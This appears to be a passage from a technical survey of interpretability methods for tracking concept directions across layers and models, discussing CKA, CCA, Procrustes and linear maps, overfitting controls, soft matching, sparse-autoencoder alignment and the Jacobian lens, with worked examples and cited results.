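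In the first row, C's direction is stable, so an old probe or steering vector needs no correction. In the second, C has turned together with A and B, which neither CKA nor CCA detects. The third row adds a stretch, which CKA detects but CCA does not. If the two coordinates were uncorrelated and had equal variance before the change, linear CKA is 1 in the second row and 0.78 in the third, while CCA is 1 in both.

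The closest rotation to the third change is still the turn by 90°. It predicts (−1, 2) for C, while the actual direction is (−1, 6), and the cosine between the two is 0.96. A gap this small would be hard to see in noisy data. Real changes can also combine a rotation with other changes. For example, a rotation recovered only about half of the accuracy that Dingeto's probes had lost.

The fourth row could mean that C turned by itself, that C disappeared and left only noise in its measured direction, or that A and B are too few to determine the map. CKA and CCA need not have fallen. If C starts with a coordinate of its own and moves to an unused one, that move is a rotation of the layer, so both scores stay at 1.

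One can separate these cases by refitting the maps on the activations of individual inputs, including inputs that differ in C, and testing them on other inputs. If one of the new maps correctly maps C from one layer to the other, C has moved relative to A and B but the layers are still linearly related. If none does, a refitted probe shows whether C can still be read.

### Large maps fit noise

A general linear map between two 4,096-dimensional layers has 16.8 million weights and can send up to 4,096 linearly independent directions to any targets. It could therefore fit a few hundred concepts perfectly even if their directions in the two layers were unrelated. An orthogonal map is nearly as flexible. Procrustes can map 100 random directions in one layer to 100 unrelated random directions in the other with an average cosine of about 0.99, though the same map would average a cosine of 0 on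 held-out directions.

A further control is to shuffle the new directions among the concepts many times and measure the held-out cosines each time. This gives the chance level, which isn't always zero. In *Five Architectures, One Shared Space*, Gabriel, Olawuyi and colleagues (2026) compared how five small language models arrange the same short texts. When they averaged the texts in each of eight categories, the models' distances between categories had a rank correlation of 0.81. With shuffled category labels, the correlation was still 0.63 on average, because even random groups of texts differ in word length and rarity.

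The held-out concepts should not be near-copies of those used for fitting, either. Predicting where "joy" has gone is easy if "happiness" helped to fit the map. Holding out whole families of concepts is safer. Gabriel and colleagues fitted a shared space on eight categories of English prose and tested it on program code and non-English text. They mapped each text's vector from one model to another and checked whether the nearest held-out vector belonged to the same text. It did for 45% of the texts, and for 84% once the fit included other examples of the same kinds of text.

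Overfitting can also make a rotation wrongly look like the right description. At the final layers, rotating all five models into a common space gave a mean accuracy of 0.91 to 0.93, compared with 0.82 to 0.85 for separate linear maps between pairs of models. In the middle layers, the linear maps were more accurate, at 0.56 to 0.67, compared with 0.26 to 0.40 for the rotations.

Every rotation is a linear map, so a general linear map can fit at least as well as a rotation, and with enough data it should not be much less accurate. At the final layers, the general map had up to 4.2 million weights to learn from 128 texts, so its lower accuracy there may come from estimation error and does not establish that the models differ only by a rotation. The methods also differed in that the rotations acted on 100 principal components and used all five models at once.

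A fairer comparison penalizes the general map for departing from the fitted rotation:

minimize ‖UM − V‖² + λ‖M − cQ‖²

where c is the best overall scale, tr(D)/‖U‖². A very large λ gives the scaled rotation, and a λ near zero gives ordinary least squares. We can choose λ by cross-validation within the fitting concepts. If the best λ is large, the data contain no evidence that the map needs more than a rotation and a scale.

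### Most of the map may be undetermined

Directions for 300 concepts span at most 300 of 4,096 dimensions, or 7%, so they don't determine where the map sends the rest. If a held-out concept's direction lies partly outside that span, part of its predicted direction is arbitrary.

This can bias the comparison between the two maps. Suppose the true change is a pure rotation and 80% of a held-out direction's squared length lies within the span. Procrustes rotates the part outside the span arbitrarily, so the predicted direction has a cosine of about 0.80 with the true one on average. Least squares usually sets that part to zero, which gives a cosine of √0.8, or about 0.89. The general map then seems better even though the true change involved no stretching.

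The remedy is to drop the part outside the span from both predictions and report what fraction of each held-out direction it made up. The no-map prediction doesn't have this problem, because it covers every dimension without estimating anything. If it predicts better than both maps, the direction may be stable, or the fitting concepts may have covered too little of the layer.

Fitting the map on activations from thousands of individual inputs determines far more of it. Another option is to keep only the leading principal components, but this can remove a low-variance concept before the comparison.

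The components must also come from the fitting data alone. Gabriel and colleagues first computed them on all their texts, which raised accuracy by 0.007 to 0.019. The size of their sample also caused accuracy to stop improving at about 200 components, because 128 centred texts can have at most 127 informative components. They at first attributed this plateau to a property of the models.

### Shared texts inflate agreement

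Estimating a concept's old and new directions from the same texts gives both estimates the same errors, which may have inflated the results of Gangloff's held-out map. Holding out concepts does not prevent this, because each held-out concept's old and new directions still come from the same texts.

The control splits each concept's texts into two halves, using one for the old layer and the other for the new. This lowers the cosines, so we need to compare them with the noise ceiling. If the ceiling is 0.80, a held-out cosine of 0.76 corresponds to a true cosine of about 0.95.

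A second control tests how much the words of the texts could explain alone. Hollowell (2026), in *The Geometry of Emotion Representations Across Scale, Depth, and Instruction Tuning*, built vectors for 171 emotions in six Gemma 2 models from the same collection of stories. Linear maps fitted on four fifths of the emotions placed each held-out emotion nearest its own vector in the other model, with a single failure across fifteen pairs of models. Hollowell then built emotion vectors from the models' embedding tables alone, without running any layer, and maps fitted to these vectors recovered every held-out emotion. The success of the first maps therefore does not prove that the models' later layers compute the emotions in the same way.

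Being nearest is also a lenient criterion. A predicted vector with a cosine of 0.3 to the right emotion and 0.1 to all the others meets it, although the vector is 73° from its target. Reporting the cosine along with the rank shows how close the prediction is.

### Testing the direction on the model

A high cosine does not guarantee that a carried-over direction still affects the model the same way. *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis* describes a useful comparison between steering the second model with the mapped vector and steering it with a vector computed directly in that model.

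*Beyond the Readout* (2026) compares several maps for transferring changes in a number's representation between text and image inputs. It measures what share of a destination-specific change's effect the transferred changes reproduce.

| Map | Average share of the effect |
|---|---|
| Direct transfer | 0.53 |
| Orthogonal map | 0.72 |
| Orthogonal map and one scale factor | 0.91 |
| Unrestricted linear map | 0.96 |

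The scale factor makes a large difference here, although it would not change any cosine. It needs the right rotation, since random rotations transferred almost nothing with or without it, and the scale alone also transferred almost nothing. Direct transfer reached 0.53, which is hard to explain if it differed from using the scale alone only in the vector's length, so direct transfer may not be a clean "no map" baseline.

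### Matching single neurons

Some measures ignore fewer changes than CKA. Khosla and Williams (2023), in *Soft Matching Distance*, allow neurons to change places but not to mix. If two layers have the same width, their score pairs each neuron with a partner in the other layer so that the average correlation is as high as possible. For unequal widths p and q, it lets neurons split their weight among several partners:

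score = max Σᵢⱼ Pᵢⱼ corr(xᵢ, yⱼ)

The weights Pᵢⱼ cannot be negative, and they add up to 1/p for each neuron in the first layer and 1/q for each neuron in the second. These fixed sums prevent a wide layer from looking similar to everything. For example, suppose that X and Y each have three neurons, with no correlation between the layers, and that Z contains all six. If each neuron in X and Y were matched to the most similar neuron in Z, both layers would match Z perfectly. Soft matching gives each a score of 0.5.

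On the square, rotating the layer by 30° lowers the score to 0.87. Rotating it by 90° lowers the score to 0 because one neuron then has the wrong sign. CKA is 1 for both rotations.

Khosla and Williams used the score to test whether image classifiers trained from different random weights develop similar individual neurons. They applied a random rotation to one network in small steps, and the score fell steadily. The same happened with networks that had different architectures or were trained on different data sets. If each network's axes were arbitrary, the rotations would have made little difference. Khosla and Williams suggest that nonlinearities such as ReLU, which act on each neuron separately, favour certain axes.

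Even soft matching misses too many changes to be used for following a concept. Swapping A and B on the square only exchanges two neurons, so the score stays at 1. The score is also an average over the layer, so if a layer has 4,096 uncorrelated neurons of equal variance, turning one concept by 90° in a single plane can leave the score at 0.9995. Layers in the residual stream share coordinates, so there is no reason to let coordinates change places when comparing them.

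### Comparing halves of a layer

Prashant Raju's feature-split stability score, introduced earlier from *Geometric Stability*, compares the distances between examples in two random halves of a layer's coordinates. It is the rank correlation between the two sets of distances, averaged over many splits.

Raju works through a small case with the same sign patterns as the square. Let u and v be the square's two columns, and take a layer of four neurons with columns 2u, v, 2u and v. The neurons can be split into two pairs in three ways. Two of these splits put one copy of 2u and one of v in each half, so both halves give the same distances and the correlation is 1. The third puts both copies of 2u in one half and both copies of v in the other, which gives a correlation of −1/2. The average over the three splits is 1/2.

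Suppose we now rotate neurons 1 and 3 so that their columns become −0.4u and 2.8u. Every dot product between examples stays the same, so CKA is 1. But v now dominates one half and u the other in the first two splits, and the correlation in each drops to 1/2. The average is (1/2 + 1/2 − 1/2)/3, or 1/6.

The drop from 0.903 to almost zero reported earlier has a similar cause. In that larger case, Raju spread five underlying variables over 64 coordinates, so each half of the coordinates contained all five. Rotating the layer onto its principal axes concentrated the variables in a few coordinates, so the two halves then contained different variables.

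If the exact scores of two layers differ, the layers differ by more than a permutation and an overall scaling. Equal scores give no information about concept directions. In Raju's larger case, a random rotation would leave the variables as spread out as before, and the score would probably stay near 0.90 while most directions turned by almost 90°. Raju also notes that a single number for the whole layer can hide instability in a few categories.

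### Matching learned features

Sparse autoencoders offer a way to follow concepts that nobody has chosen in advance. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, distinguish two things that researchers could mean by aligned concepts when each representation has its own encoder and decoder:

- Translation means that the features found in the first representation, put through the second one's decoder, reconstruct the second representation's activations.
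- Concept consistency means that the same input activates the same features to the same degree in both.

With linear encoders and decoders, training for either property gives the same encoders as CCA. The two properties are also equivalent for nonlinear encoders if reconstruction is perfect and no two sets of feature activities decode to the same vector. Sparse autoencoders can violate the second condition because they have more features than dimensions. For example, if feature C's direction is the sum of A's and B's, activating C alone produces the same vector as activating A and B together. Translation can then be perfect even when the two encoders activate different features.

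Dhimoila and colleagues tested the difference on three image models. They scored each of the two properties by combining several tests, such as whether removing a feature has the expected effect after transfer.

| Training objective, added to reconstruction | Translation score | Consistency score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Translation | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| Consistency | 0.14 | 0.60 |
| Both | 0.73 | 0.62 |
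| Only matching overall distributions | 0.14 | 0.00 |
| Matching distributions, plus both objectives on 1% of the inputs | 0.73 | 0.80 |

The last two rows concern cases with few paired inputs. Making the two sets of activations similar in overall distribution did not match individual inputs or features, but adding a small share of pairs fixed this. Human participants in a study could also match features with high alignment scores by their example images more easily than features from autoencoders trained without alignment.

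Neither property determines a feature's direction. Each representation has its own decoder, so a feature can respond identically to every input while its decoder vectors in the two layers are perpendicular. When the layers share coordinates, we should also compute the cosine similarity between those vectors. The framework focuses on what the representations have in common, and a concept present in only one of them may have no counterpart to follow.

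### The Jacobian lens

Within one model, we can also relate directions at different layers through the model's own computation. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, do this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a matrix that lists how much each output coordinate changes when each input coordinate changes slightly. For layer ℓ, they compute

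J = average of ∂(final residual stream) / ∂(residual stream at layer ℓ)

over 1,000 texts, over the tokens where the change begins, and over the same and all later tokens where it has an effect. A small change v at layer ℓ then becomes, on average, Jv at the final layer.

In an earlier example, a layer turned a concept from (1, 0) to (1, 0.51) by adding to its vector. If the remaining layers always add 0.51 times the first coordinate to the second, J sends (1, 0) to (1, 0.51) and accounts for the whole turn. To compare a concept's directions at two layers, we could multiply each direction by its own layer's J and take the cosine between the results. A high cosine would mean that the two directions have similar average effects on the final layer, even if the directions themselves are very different.

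Gurnee and colleagues work backward from the output to earlier layers. The model scores each token with an output vector w, and Jᵀw is the direction at layer ℓ that most raises this score on average. If w is (0, 1) in the example, Jᵀw is (0.51, 1). This gives a word such as "soccer" a vector at every layer. The older logit lens uses w at every layer, as if J were the identity matrix. The two methods agree in the last several layers and differ in earlier ones.

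J comes from the model's gradients, so it cannot overfit a set of matched concept directions. It also captures causal effects, while a fitted map captures only correlations. For example, the tuned lens, which fits a map at each layer to predict the model's output, tended to skip unstated intermediate steps and show the final answer too early.

A lens vector and a difference of means can point in very different directions. Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors from a model's activations and approximated each with a sum of 16 lens vectors. This lens part accounted for only 6% to 7% of the concept vector's variance. They then tried to change which item the model said it was thinking of by swapping one item's vector for another's. The new item was among the model's five most likely answers in 88% of trials when they swapped pure lens vectors, 59% when they swapped the lens part of the concept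 vectors, and 5% when they swapped the remainder. The lens therefore tracks what the model is ready to put into words, which is a small part of what separates texts with the concept from texts without it.

For mathematical concepts, the overlap is even smaller. Gangloff found that the median cosine between a concept's difference of means and the lens vector for its name was 0.02 in one model and 0.01 in another. For emotions, the averages were 0.06 and 0.09.

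The lens also averages over contexts, so it can miss a direction that has different effects in different texts, and it describes only small changes. It has one vector per token, so without an extension it leaves out concepts that have no one-word name. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the layers, and Gurnee and colleagues cannot say whether these layers hold nothing to read or the lens fails there.

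They also used CKA to compare the lens vectors of all tokens between layers, and found three blocks of layers with similar geometry. Since CKA ignores rotations, the tokens' vectors could all rotate together steadily within a block without lowering the score. Cosines between the same token's vectors at different layers would show whether this happens.
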